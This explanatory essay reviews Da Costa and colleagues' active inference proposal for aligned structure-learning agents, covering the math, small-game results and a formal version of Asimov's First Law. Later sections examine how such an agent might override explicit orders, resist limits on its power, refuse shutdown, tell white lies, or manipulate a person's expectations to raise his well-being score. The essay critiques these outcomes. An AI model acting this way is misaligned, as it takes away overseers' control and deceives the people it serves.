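# "Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents" by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues

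## The paper and the theory of agency it starts from

*Possible principles for aligned structure learning agents* (2024), by Lancelot Da Costa, Tomáš Gavenčiak and colleagues, is a theoretical paper on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave in line with human values and intentions. The authors argue that an artificial agent could become aligned by learning a good model of the world, if that model includes a good model of what people want. The agent would have to work out for itself which hidden things exist and how they cause one another, which they call structure learning, and do the same for the minds of other agents. As an illustration, they turn Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics into a sketch of a mathematical objective. The paper is a roadmap and reports no experiments.

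Da Costa, the first author, and Karl Friston, the last, work at VERSES, a company that builds AI on the theory behind the paper. Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, originated that theory. Gavenčiak is at Charles University in Prague, David Hyland at Oxford, Mandana Samiei and Cristian Dragos-Manta at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and Adeel Razi at Monash University in Melbourne. The remaining author is Candice Pattisapu. Da Costa did part of the work during research visits to Yoshua Bengio and Bernhard Schölkopf, who are prominent advocates of machine learning that discovers causes.

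Da Costa and colleagues first posted the paper on 30 September 2024 and revised it on 15 July 2025. A version dated 27 August 2025 is labelled "accepted version". The revised abstract makes the same argument as the first but adds "model discovery" as another name for structure learning. The longer reference list includes newer systems such as AXIOM, a 2025 program that learns to play simple games in minutes.

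### The agent, the world and the boundary between them

The paper starts from active inference, a theory in which perception, learning and action all serve to raise the evidence for the agent's own model of the world. The theory developed from Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that perception is unconscious inference, through predictive coding, and then the hypothesis that the brain is Bayesian, meaning that it revises probabilities as data come in. Active inference added action to these ideas in the mid-2000s. An agent whose predictions fail can revise its beliefs or change the world until the predictions come true, and either response raises the evidence for its model.

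The formal account divides the world into four kinds of state. External states are everything outside the agent, and internal states are everything inside it. The boundary between them consists of sensory states, through which external states affect the agent, and active states, through which the agent affects external states. Internal states don't directly influence sensory states, and external states don't directly influence active states. Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov blanket, meaning that someone who knows the boundary states learns nothing more about the internal states from the external ones.

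The modeller decides where to draw the boundary, and in active inference it usually goes around the brain instead of the body. When a person reaches for a cup, the arm's position counts as an external state, the feeling of where the arm is counts as a sensory state, and whatever the brain does to move the arm counts as an active state. In most work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, the boundary is further out.

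So far this describes any object with an inside. The theory brings in something like a mind by mapping each internal state to a belief, meaning a probability distribution over external states. As sensory input changes the internal state, the belief changes too, and under the theory's assumptions it moves towards the one that Bayes' rule would give.

### One score for perception and action

A generative model, or world model, is a probability distribution over how hidden causes produce an agent's observations. Write η for the external states and o for the observations, and leave out the agent's own states for simplicity. The model is then the probability of an observation given its cause, times the prior probability of that cause:

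P(o, η) = P(o | η) × P(η)

Model evidence is the probability that the model assigns to the data actually received, added up over all the causes that might have produced them:

P(o) = Σ P(o | η) × P(η)

For any rich model this sum has far too many terms to compute, so the agent works with a substitute. Let Q(η) be its current belief about the external states. Variational free energy is

F = KL[Q(η) ‖ P(η | o)] − log P(o)

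where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero only when they agree. Since the divergence is never negative, F is always at least as large as the negative log evidence. It is also computable, because the same quantity equals the average, under Q, of log Q(η) − log P(o, η), and that expression needs only the belief and the model. Machine learning researchers use it with the sign reversed, under the name "evidence lower bound".

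An invented example shows how an agent can lower its free energy, F, by revising a belief or by acting. The agent's model gives rain a probability of 0.2, and wet pavement a probability of 0.9 if it rains and 0.1 if it doesn't. The agent sees wet pavement. The probability of this observation under the model is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and its negative natural logarithm is 1.35 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. If the agent keeps its belief in rain at 0.2, its free energy is 1.86. Revising the belief to 0.69, the Bayesian answer, lowers free energy to 1.35, the lowest value that a change of belief can reach. Walking into a covered arcade can lower it further, because dry pavement has a probability of 0.74 under the model, and free energy there can fall to 0.30.

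The alignment proposal depends on the agent seeking outcomes, such as dry pavement, merely because its model makes them likely, which may seem strange.

### Choosing between actions

Free energy scores a belief against data that have already arrived. Planning concerns data that have not, and for this active inference uses a second quantity, expected free energy. In the same simplified notation, with a for a course of action:

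G(a) = KL[P(η | a) ‖ P(η)] + E[−log P(o | η)]

Lower is better, and the probability of a course of action falls off exponentially as G rises. The first term is risk, the divergence of the outcomes predicted under the action from the outcomes the agent prefers. The second is ambiguity, which is how uncertain observations are expected to be once the hidden state is given. (E stands for the average over what the agent predicts will happen.)

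Suppose a user tells an assistant to cancel "the meeting with Sam" and the calendar holds two of them. The assistant's preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to cancelling the right meeting. If it deletes one at random, it has an even chance of being right, and the risk is 1.6 nats. If it asks first and then cancels the right one 98 times in 100, the risk is about 0.004 nats. Asking also has lower ambiguity, because the reply to a direct question is usually clear. After a mistaken deletion, the user might complain at once or notice nothing for a week, so the assistant's observations are a poor guide to what it has done. Risk also rises as a mistake becomes less acceptable. If the preferred probability of the wrong cancellation were one in ten thousand, the risk of deleting at random would be 3.9 nats.

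An economist would describe the assistant's choice in terms of expected utility, plus perhaps the value of finding things out. The two descriptions are close. If the utility of an observation is the logarithm of its preferred probability, then

G ≥ −(expected utility) − (expected information gain)

where information gain is how far an observation is expected to shift the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. Turned around, the sum of utility and information gain can never be less than −G, so an action with a low G comes with a guaranteed floor under that sum. This is why Da Costa and colleagues call expected free energy a conservative bound. The bound is exact when the agent would draw the same conclusions from an observation whether it started from the states it predicts or from the states it prefers. For a designer the attraction is that curiosity comes with the objective. Many reinforcement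 learning systems need a separate exploration bonus, and someone has to decide how much it should weigh against reward.

### Expectations that serve as preferences

The risk term compares P(η | a) with P(η). Both come from the same model, the first with the action taken into account and the second without it. The agent prefers whatever its model makes probable before it settles on an action, so there is no separate list of goals. Da Costa and colleagues write that the generative model describes "how things should behave from its perspective", and that behaviour fulfils those preferences.

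The idea that expecting something and wanting it are the same is easiest to accept for body temperature. A person's model, which here includes what evolution has built in, makes 37 °C overwhelmingly likely. Cold skin is therefore improbable data, and the person gets rid of it by shivering or fetching a coat.

In reinforcement learning, a world model predicts what will happen, and a separate reward function, supplied from outside, scores how good it is. Two chess players can agree completely about the rules, the position and the likely winner while wanting opposite results, and a reward function for each player captures the difference. In active inference, the players' generative models must differ, because those models contain their preferences. A designer who starts with a reward function can usually turn it into a preferred distribution, since log probabilities can be read as rewards. But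 if preferences are part of a world model, anyone who learns another agent's world model also learns that agent's preferences. The paper's route to alignment, including its later definition of well-being as log evidence, depends on this step.

The obvious objection is that people expect many things they do not want. A prisoner, for example, expects to wake up in a cell. Active inference can handle this by separating the forecast, which depends on his circumstances and available actions, from the preferred distribution, which does not. But then only part of the model represents his preferences, and someone who wants to learn them has to know which part. In artificial agents, the designer commonly writes that part by hand, and how to write it is itself a research question. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), for example, deals with soft goals, hard goals and the shaping of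 goals. Preferences may also depend on the history of data, which lets an agent learn them, but an agent that has met almost only bad outcomes might come to prefer them.

### Does the theory rule anything out?

In the physical version of the theory, P is the distribution that the whole world, including the agent, follows. The agent's most likely behaviour is then, by definition, the behaviour with the highest probability under P. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the link between likely behaviour and high model evidence "a tautology". They also describe it as a simple observation that "underwrites all that follows".

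Critics have asked what can follow from a tautology. A stone at the foot of a hill also maximises the evidence for a model, because it does what stones in that position most probably do. If this description fits an agent whatever it does, no behaviour could count against the description.

Defenders compare the free energy principle, the physical claim underlying active inference, to the principle of least action in mechanics, which physicists use to write down theories. They answer that scientists should test the generative model proposed for a particular system rather than the general principle. Takuya Isomura and colleagues (2023), for instance, inferred a generative model from the early responses of cultured rat neurons and used it to predict how the network would learn. Utility theory is similar, since almost any consistent pattern of choices maximises some utility function, and economists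 learn something only once they specify which one. Da Costa and colleagues take the same view when they treat behaviour as a function of the generative model alone and call the choice of the right kind of model an open problem. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory depend almost entirely on a model that nobody has yet built.

Other criticisms concern the steps that come after the tautology. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley studied some of the simplest systems to which the principle should apply, linear ones with random noise and weak coupling. They found that the required boundary existed only in a narrow range of cases, and that the argument from a system's dynamics to inference relied on confusing the behaviour of its average state with the average of its behaviour,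 which is different in general. Conor Heins and Da Costa replied in a comment that accepted part of the first point, agreeing that a system whose parts interact sparsely does not automatically have a Markov blanket. The 2024 paper assumes at the outset that the boundary exists, which is a modest assumption for software with defined inputs and outputs but a larger one for living things.

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021), Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley argued that expected free energy is not simply variational free energy extended into the future. The extension they considered natural discourages exploration, so the curiosity of active inference agents would have to come from the choice of objective and not from minimising free energy as such. Da Costa and colleagues derive the formula differently. They start from the probabilities of whole paths through time and obtain expected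 free energy "at a sufficiently high level of coarse-graining", that is, when one ignores enough fine detail, and they describe its name as an analogy. This answers the objection to the derivation, but which real agents satisfy the coarse-graining condition remains an open question, and Da Costa and colleagues list greater mathematical rigour among the remaining tasks.

An engineer could set much of this theory aside and program an agent to minimise expected free energy whether or not nature does so. Da Costa and colleagues encourage that reading when they reduce their practical commitments to evidence maximisation, planning with a model, and approximate Bayesian inference, all of which have wide support in cognitive science and AI. But the claim that an agent's preferences are the same as its expectations does not follow from Bayesian inference or from planning, and they acknowledge that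 their alignment proposal relies heavily on active inference here. If what a person expects can differ from what she wants, an AI could learn how she sees the world without learning what she would like it to do.

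## The case for agents that learn the structure of their world

In active inference, an agent's preferences are part of its world model, which researchers have usually written by hand for each task. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, described structure learning as the alternative to handwritten models, but acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out all the mechanisms by which living things do it. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) addresses the problem for machines.

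### What the agent has to infer

Da Costa and colleagues represent the world outside the agent as a causal network, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. The agent has to infer the network itself (m), the parameters that set how strongly each cause acts (θ), and the present states of the variables (s). Someone who finds an unlabelled switch in a new flat faces the same task. Whether the switch controls the hall lamp is part of the network, how reliably the lamp responds is a parameter, and whether the lamp is on now is a state. Many learning programs are given the network and infer only the parameters and states. A structure learner must also work out the network, including variables that nobody has pointed out, such as a fuse.

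To compare networks, the agent uses the evidence that each gives to the data. With d for the data and η for the states, parameters and network together, log evidence is accuracy minus complexity:

log P(d) = E[log P(d | η)] − KL[P(η | d) ‖ P(η)]

E is the average over the posterior, which is what the agent believes after seeing the data. Accuracy is how well those beliefs fit the data, and complexity is how much they differ from the prior.

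Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. In one model, the coin is fair. In another, every possible bias is equally likely beforehand. The unknown-bias model fits better, with an accuracy of −6.55 nats against −6.93. But fitting it requires updating the belief about the bias, which carries a complexity penalty of 0.64 nats, while the fair-coin model has nothing to adjust. The penalty lowers the unknown-bias model's total to −7.19, below the fair-coin model's −6.93, so the simpler model is better. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the better fit outweighs the penalty, and the unknown-bias model has more than 400 times the evidence. An extra arrow in a causal network is like the unknown bias because it adds parameters that must be estimated from the data.

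A network in which A causes B and one in which B causes A can fit the same data equally well, however much data there is. Da Costa and colleagues therefore want the agent to hold a probability distribution over networks instead of committing to the best one. They also want it to update its beliefs about states after every observation, about parameters after a small batch of observations, and about the network after a larger batch.

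Learning structure is difficult because there are so many candidate networks. If arrows may not form loops, there are 25 possible networks on three variables, 543 on four and 29,281 on five. On ten there are about 4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer checking a million a second would need about 130,000 years to check them all. These figures assume that the agent already knows which variables exist.

### Narrowing the search

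Bayesian model reduction saves work by scoring a new prior from a posterior that the agent has already computed. The likelihood, P(d | η), stays the same when the prior changes, so the ratio of the evidence under the two priors is

P_new(d) / P_old(d) = E[P_new(η) / P_old(η)]

where the average runs over the old posterior. Suppose the agent begins with a prior of (0.5, 0.5) on "no link" and "link" between two variables, and the data move it to (0.9, 0.1). A prior of (0.9, 0.1) would have had 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.64 times the evidence. A prior of (1, 0), which rules the link out, would have had 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times the evidence.

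So the formula gives its highest score to a prior that is certain. It would do the same on much weaker data, since a posterior of (0.6, 0.4) still gives the prior (1, 0) a ratio of 1.2. But once the agent gives the link a prior probability of zero, no later observation can raise it, so an agent that reduces its model too early could be left with a wrong model. Da Costa and colleagues therefore advise starting from a prior that spreads probability widely and using the method only after enough data have been collected.

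The same shortcut can help an agent choose experiments. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) added a term to expected free energy that favours actions likely to distinguish between candidate models. They tested this on a three-ball puzzle in which the agent sees a ball's colour only by looking at it and must discover the rule behind the correct choice. The agent already knows everything about how the puzzle works except the rule, so Friston and colleagues call the method "only a partial solution" to the problem of discovering rules in an unfamiliar game.

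Counting equivalent models only once would also save work. If two hidden variables play interchangeable roles, swapping their labels produces an equivalent network. The labels of ten such variables can be arranged in 3.6 million ways. A prior that gives every labelled network the same probability therefore inadvertently favours large networks, which have more duplicates. Da Costa and colleagues propose assigning one prior probability to each group of equivalent models, and similar probabilities to models that describe the world in similar ways.

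This last step requires a measure of distance between models. Information geometry provides such measures for models with the same variables and parameters. But when one model has an extra variable, the usual measures give an infinite distance, even if the variable hardly matters. No usable replacement is known yet, so this remedy is still a research problem.

Core knowledge would narrow the search by building in assumptions that hold in any natural world. Developmental psychologists credit infants with core knowledge of objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups and other minds. One such assumption is that objects affect each other only by contact, whereas agents can interact at a distance. If two things seem to influence each other across a room, Da Costa and colleagues write, the learner can be certain that at least one is an agent. But magnets also influence each other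 at a distance, so it is safer to build in such knowledge as a tendency that evidence can override. Thomas Pouncy and Samuel Gershman did this in 2022 with game-playing agents, and the agents' learning then looked more like people's.

The agent still has to search the remaining networks. One approach is to keep a few candidates and improve them. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, for example, repeatedly make a small random change to a network and accept or reject it, so that they spend most of their time on probable networks. They often stay near one good explanation and miss another. Another approach is to represent a distribution over all the networks under consideration. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, do this by training a neural network to build causal networks piece by piece, generating each one roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. They may be better at finding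 several rival explanations, but they can be slow to train, which matters because an agent has to make inferences in real time. Da Costa and colleagues leave the choice of method open.

### A set of parts for building models

The agent could search only the networks that it can assemble from a small set of parts. Da Costa and colleagues list four requirements for what they call a universal class of models. The class must be expressive enough to approximate any natural interaction between an agent and its surroundings, yet coarse enough to search. Each model in it must be interpretable by humans and must support fast action, perception and learning.

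The more expressive a class of models is, the harder it is to search. Computer programs can describe almost any world, but for that reason there are far too many of them to try. *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents* (Da Costa, 2024), a short companion paper, proposes the same compromise as the main paper, building models by stacking two kinds of part.

The part for discrete events is a partially observed Markov decision process. It has a list of hidden states, and the agent sees only clues to the current one. The next state depends on the current state and on what the agent does. Several of these processes can run side by side, for example one for an object's position and another for its colour. They can also be layered, with slower processes setting the context for faster ones below. Extra states can represent speed or acceleration, which gives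 the process a kind of memory.

The component for continuous motion is a switching linear system. On a pool table, a ball in the open follows one simple equation, and a ball hitting one of the four cushions follows another. A discrete state records which situation the ball is in and selects the equation. That state also depends on the ball's position, so reaching a cushion triggers the switch. Each piece is easy to interpret, and together they produce a path that no single linear equation could describe.

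With enough pieces, such a system can approximate very complicated motion. But each added piece is more to learn and interpret, so there is still a tradeoff between expressiveness and tractability within the model. The present version also cannot represent disturbances that are correlated over time, such as gusts of wind, though Da Costa and colleagues suggest an extension that would allow this. They expect this class of models to be insufficient for many purposes and invite others to look for its limits.

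### Evidence from small games

The 2024 paper cites as evidence programs built on related ideas. The oldest, EMPA, uses theory-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a game by inferring its rules. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. EMPA describes each game as a short program listing the kinds of object, what happens when they touch, and how to win or lose. A game with only ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA scores them by Bayesian inference, causes collisions of kinds it has not yet seen, and plans with the most probable description.

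Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Their measure of efficiency rewards completing levels in few steps. EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 games. Double DQN, a neural network agent that learns by trial and error, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67. In one puzzle, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and did not complete the others within a million.

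Much of this advantage came from what the designers supplied. They gave EMPA a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and specified from the start which object it controls and which are walls. Its candidate descriptions also use the language the games were written in. Da Costa calls this reliance on a shared language the fundamental limitation of the approach, since outside a game nobody can give the agent a language known to contain a true description of its world. Tsividis and colleagues say they did not intend the neural agents as a serious rival account of human learning, and used them to show how much built-in knowledge could help.

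Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, removed some of this help. Their program starts from pixels. One part groups the pixels into objects, another sorts the objects into types, a third stores simple linear motions such as falling or bouncing, and a fourth learns when objects switch between motions. When no existing component explains an observation well enough, AXIOM adds one. Every 500 frames it tries merging components, a form of Bayesian model reduction. Merging can turn several separate misses into the general rule that the player loses points when a ball reaches the bottom of the screen.

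The team tested AXIOM on ten simple games it had designed, with 10,000 steps of play in each, and compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two neural network agents noted for learning from little data. The table gives average total reward over ten runs, and includes results for AXIOM without merging and without the curiosity term that rewards gaining information.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without curiosity |
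|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

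AXIOM had the highest average of the three agents in six games and tied for the highest in two. Both other agents had higher averages on Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues describe AXIOM as better or on a par in every game. AXIOM's leads on Gold and Hunt are very large and mostly disappear without merging, which is good evidence that model reduction can help an agent generalise.

Active inference automatically gives the agent an incentive to explore. Removing this curiosity raised the average score over 10,000 steps in eight of the ten games, though usually by less than the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity can lead the agent into situations that are informative but penalised. Over a longer period, the information might help the agent enough to make up for those penalties.

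AXIOM also has fewer parameters, with 0.3 to 1.6 million compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, much faster than either, but planning adds 252 to 534 milliseconds. This makes each step faster than with DreamerV3 but slower than with BBF, which does not plan.

A later program, described in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, starts with even less. Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) used one game of their own design, played on a grid of 12 by 9 pixels, in which a paddle returns a ball towards rows of targets while bombs fall. From 10,000 frames of random play, the program identified which pixels and signals vary together and grouped them under hidden states. It then went through further random games, keeping only sequences of events that lead to or from a reward and discarding those that end in a loss. After about 170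 games, it had a model with 986 high-level states. It used that model to choose its moves in the next 50 games, and in each one it earned the maximum of 11 rewards with no losses.

The result shows that an agent can build a working model without a designer specifying its variables. It is weaker evidence of efficiency, because Friston and colleagues ran no rival method on the game and the 170 games include only those in which random play earned a reward. The program also has no concept of distance, so it cannot generalize a ball's movement from one part of the screen to another and has to observe the transitions it will need. When the researchers ended the second stage early, the agent began to miss the ball. They think the method is highly unlikely to be able to learn chess, because it looks for cycles that return to rewarding states and a chess game ends at checkmate.

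### The dispute over scale

The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which learn about the world differently. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes how a network trained to predict the next frame of a video or the next word of a text can pick up regularities about objects, actions and their consequences. Nobody has to specify the variables, and the training data can cover homes, offices and laboratories as well as games. Programs built on explicit structure have not shown comparable breadth. DreamerV3 already plays Atari games and Minecraft, which Heins and colleagues leave to future work.

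Da Costa and colleagues claim efficiency in return. The game results support this claim to the extent that they show a program with suitable assumptions can learn a small game from far less play than a neural network starting from nothing. This could matter a great deal for robots because, as Zhu points out, trial and error in the physical world is expensive and the situation often cannot be reset. But a large pretrained network starts a new game with knowledge from its earlier training, much as EMPA starts with knowledge from its designers. A fairer test would give both kinds of system the same unfamiliar game and count the steps each needs to learn it, but none of these three studies included a pretrained network.

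The results are also narrower than the problem the paper poses. AXIOM decides how many objects, types and motions there are, but its designers fixed the four parts and the connections between them. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* infers which variables belong together, but allows each only one parent in the layer above. These restrictions are sensible and are much of the reason the programs work. But because of them, nobody has yet shown this approach finding an unrestricted causal network in a complicated world, which it would have to do to be "scalable" in the sense that matters here.

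Interpretability has better support. A person can inspect AXIOM to see where on the screen it predicts a loss of points, or what path it predicts for a ball. The researchers could also give it the information that colours might change midway, so that it identified objects by shape and recovered its performance. A model of an office or a hospital may not be as easy to read. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, a last round of compression cut the number of high-level states by about 30 per cent by letting one state stand for any of several situations, which already makes the model harder to follow.

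Da Costa and colleagues see a role for neural networks. They suggest training them to make quick guesses about states, parameters and structure, which slower Bayesian inference could then refine. This hybrid might combine the range of neural networks with the interpretability of Bayesian models, but AXIOM provides no evidence about it because it avoids neural networks by design.

For alignment, the content of the learned models matters as much as their size. Of these programs, EMPA comes closest to modelling what another agent wants, but the only goals it can attribute to a game character are chasing something and avoiding it.

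## The alignment proposal and Asimov's Laws as an objective

An assistant needs to know more about a person than what she seeks and avoids. Da Costa and colleagues want an agent to learn another agent's whole world model, including its preferences, and then act on those preferences. No such agent exists yet. They present the idea as a new way of thinking about alignment and illustrate it with Asimov's Laws, which they say are not a practical solution.

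### Well-being, alignment and empathy

The proposal starts from a definition. If d is the data an agent has at time t, and P is the agent's own generative model, then

well-being(t) = log P(d) = −harm(t)

An agent is well off when its model assigns high probability to what happens to it. Suppose a commuter's model gives her usual train a 0.9 chance of running. If the train runs, her harm is 0.1 nats, and if it doesn't, her harm is 2.3 nats. Harm is zero only if her model gave everything that happened a probability of 1, meaning she was certain of it in advance.

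Being aligned with someone means having high evidence under that person's model. An assistant that completes tasks as intended does what the user's model of helpful behaviour predicts, while harmful or erratic behaviour is improbable under that model. This condition is easy to satisfy. Da Costa and colleagues point out that a rock at rest may be aligned with a person without being helpful.

They therefore want an agent that can tell how others are doing. They call an agent empathetic if it models other agents and their mental states. Such an agent infers the world model that would explain what another agent seems to observe and do, and uses that model to estimate the other agent's well-being. It also has a reason to ask people about their state and plans, since the answers reduce ambiguity.

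Da Costa and colleagues warn that empathy in this sense does not alone guarantee benevolence or safety, because a competitive or hostile agent could use its model of others to manipulate them. They suggest requiring the agent to comply with others' preferences, but acknowledge that even a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good, for example by telling white lies.

### The First Law

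Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being or letting one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the other two.

To formalise the First Law, Da Costa and colleagues imagine an empathetic agent whose only preference is that one other agent, the target agent, does not come to harm. They take expected free energy and discard every external variable except the target agent's harm, h:

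G(a) = KL[P(h | a, d) ‖ P(h | d)] + E[−log P(o | h, d)]

Here d is the empathetic agent's data. Risk now compares predicted harm with a preferred distribution over harm, and ambiguity is the expected uncertainty of observations given the level of harm. The designer makes low harm more probable than high harm in the preferred distribution, for example by having the probability fall exponentially as harm rises. The agent must still model traffic, illness and anything else that affects the person, but these influence its choices only through h. The agent can also score doing nothing, so the objective covers inaction too.

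Da Costa and colleagues argue that expected free energy makes agents cautious, because the risk term steers them away from outcomes that the preferred distribution makes improbable. A calculation with invented numbers, which is not in the paper, shows that this caution depends on the preferred distribution. Suppose harm is either low or high and ambiguity is the same for every action. The table gives the risk in nats for two values of the probability that the preferred distribution assigns to high harm.

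| Predicted chance of high harm | Risk if the preferred chance is 0.05 | Risk if the preferred chance is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.324 | 1.462 |
| 0.10 | 0.021 | 0.367 |
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.001 |

If the preferred chance of high harm is 0.05, the agent avoids the most dangerous action but ranks the action with a 10 per cent chance of high harm above the harmless one. This happens because the objective rewards matching the preferred distribution, so an action that caused high harm exactly 5 per cent of the time would have zero risk. An agent that maximised expected utility, with the logarithm of the preferred probability as its utility, would choose the harmless action.

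A preferred chance of 0.001 puts these three actions in the right order, but the fault remains on a smaller scale. When the preferred chance is small, the agent ranks the harmless action below any action whose chance of high harm is above zero but less than about 2.7 times the preferred chance. If the preferred chance were zero, every action with any chance of high harm would have infinite risk, and the agent could not tell a small danger from a large one. So the designer has to choose a very small number, and much of the agent's caution depends on that choice.

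If the agent chose actions at random with probability proportional to exp(−G), it would take the most dangerous of the three actions 27 per cent of the time with the first preference and 12 per cent with the second. Always taking the action with the lowest G would avoid this.

The ambiguity term, as written, also makes the probability of an observation depend on the person's harm but not on the agent's action, so asking a question cannot make her state easier to read. The agent can reduce ambiguity only by making some levels of harm more likely than others. Suppose a signal is 99 per cent reliable when she is suffering and 80 per cent reliable when she is well. If the preferred probability of high harm is 0.05, the probability that best satisfies the objective is 0.076, because suffering is easier to recognise. Keeping the action in the ambiguity term would let the objective reward questions,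 as Da Costa and colleagues intend.

### Several people and longer periods

To protect several people, the agent predicts harm for each of them and compares the predictions with a joint preferred distribution. The simplest choice treats everyone equally and independently by multiplying identical distributions for each person. If the people protected are all the humans in the environment, this gives a version of Asimov's First Law. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that including non-human agents may be better still. They regard the choice of joint distribution as an ethical and societal question beyond the paper's scope.

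Even the simplest choice has ethical consequences. Suppose two people each face a 10 per cent chance of high harm, and the preferred chance is 5 per cent for each. If the two outcomes are independent, the total risk is 0.041 nats. If either both people will be harmed or neither will, it is 0.366 nats. The agent would therefore make a considerable effort to avoid harm to both people at once, even though the expected number of victims is the same. Many people would approve, but this preference is a side effect of a choice made for mathematical convenience.

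Nats are also a doubtful unit for comparing harm between people. When a train is cancelled, a passenger who was 99 per cent sure it would run suffers 4.6 nats of harm, while one who gave it an even chance suffers 0.7. Further poor treatment would likewise count as less harm to someone who was used to it.

The agent also looks ahead only as far as it thinks the target agent does, because it works from the target's world model. It would therefore not protect a toddler from something a year away, even if she would certainly mind it when it came. Da Costa and colleagues recognise this problem and expect it to ease when there are several target agents, since the agent would then adopt the longest of their horizons. This could help if the targets are a toddler and her far-sighted parent, but not if an assistant has a single short-sighted user. The agent also cannot learn what the toddler will come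 to want just by looking further ahead.

### Obedience and self-protection as by-products

Da Costa and colleagues leave the Second and Third Laws out of the objective. They bring back the other external variables with a flat preference, so the agent at first favours no outcome over another. It then learns preferences about these variables from experience. They expect it to learn the preferences that best help it prevent harm. Disobeying people counts as harming them in the paper's sense, so the agent would learn to obey. It can prevent harm only while it exists, so it might also learn to protect itself.

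This means the agent obeys people and protects itself only to the extent that doing so reduces harm. Da Costa and colleagues concede that the agent would do what makes people better off, even without their knowledge and "even if these explicitly order otherwise". For example, if someone orders another drink, the agent might refuse because it predicts that the hangover will be worse than the annoyance of being refused.

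Da Costa and colleagues suggest that an agent's power to intervene should possibly be limited until it understands well enough what benefits people. This is sensible, but the objective doesn't impose such a limit, so someone else would have to impose it and decide when the agent understands enough. An agent that expected to prevent more harm without the limit would have a reason to resist it.

The paper's discussion of the Laws does not mention shutdown, where the difference from Asimov's version is especially important. Asimov's robot must obey an order to switch itself off, because obedience ranks above self-protection. In the learned version, the robot weighs the harm of disobeying against the harm it expects if it is switched off. If it predicts 2 nats of harm from refusing and 5 nats from being switched off, an agent with a strong preference for low harm will refuse. It will refuse even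 if the prediction is wrong, and bad predictions are a common reason for wanting to switch a machine off.

### Is a predictable life a good one?

The definition of well-being has a more basic problem. If a man expects with probability 0.95 to be in pain each day, and he is, his harm is 0.05 nats a day. The harm is the same for someone who expects with equal confidence to be comfortable, and is. A day without pain would count as 3 nats of harm to the man. If P contains his ordinary forecasts, an agent trying to protect him would have a reason to keep him in pain.

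An agent could also raise his score by making his life more monotonous, with the same meals, rooms and visitors every day. Or it could change what he expects. Convincing him that he will never walk again would reduce the harm of not walking.

Psychologists and philosophers have debated a similar difficulty, known as the dark room problem. If minds exist to avoid surprise, meaning data that their models make improbable, why don't people go into a dark, quiet room and stay there? *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this question as a conversation. Thornton argued that an agent without a suitable model of the world should go to the room, but that if the agent may have any model at all, the theory seems true by definition. Friston answered that surprise depends on the model, which evolution and development have shaped. An animal that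 expects a rich and changing environment will find the room surprising and leave, while some cave-dwelling species will stay.

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) thought this answer could explain any behaviour, since one can always say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still. They also took up the philosopher Colin Klein's point that someone lying in the dark could predict his growing hunger well, so avoiding prediction errors gives him no obvious reason to eat.

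Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that reducing errors over the long term requires exploration, which leads people out of the room. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied in *Controlled Optimism* that some expectations about the body are innate and held with great confidence. People keep expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, which drives them to look for food.

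The second reply is the better defence of the paper's definition. If the man in pain has a deep expectation of being free of it, and experience cannot remove that expectation, his pain remains improbable under his model and his well-being is low. An AI could not easily talk him out of the expectation either. But Van de Cruys and colleagues also say that few goals are absolute. People adopt many of their expectations from parents and peers, and a hunger striker's convictions can override the signals from her body. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz may revise that goal when she finds she is not very good at maths. An assistant that talks to someone every day could influence goals of this kind, so the reply works much better for a need such as food than for ambitions or political convictions.

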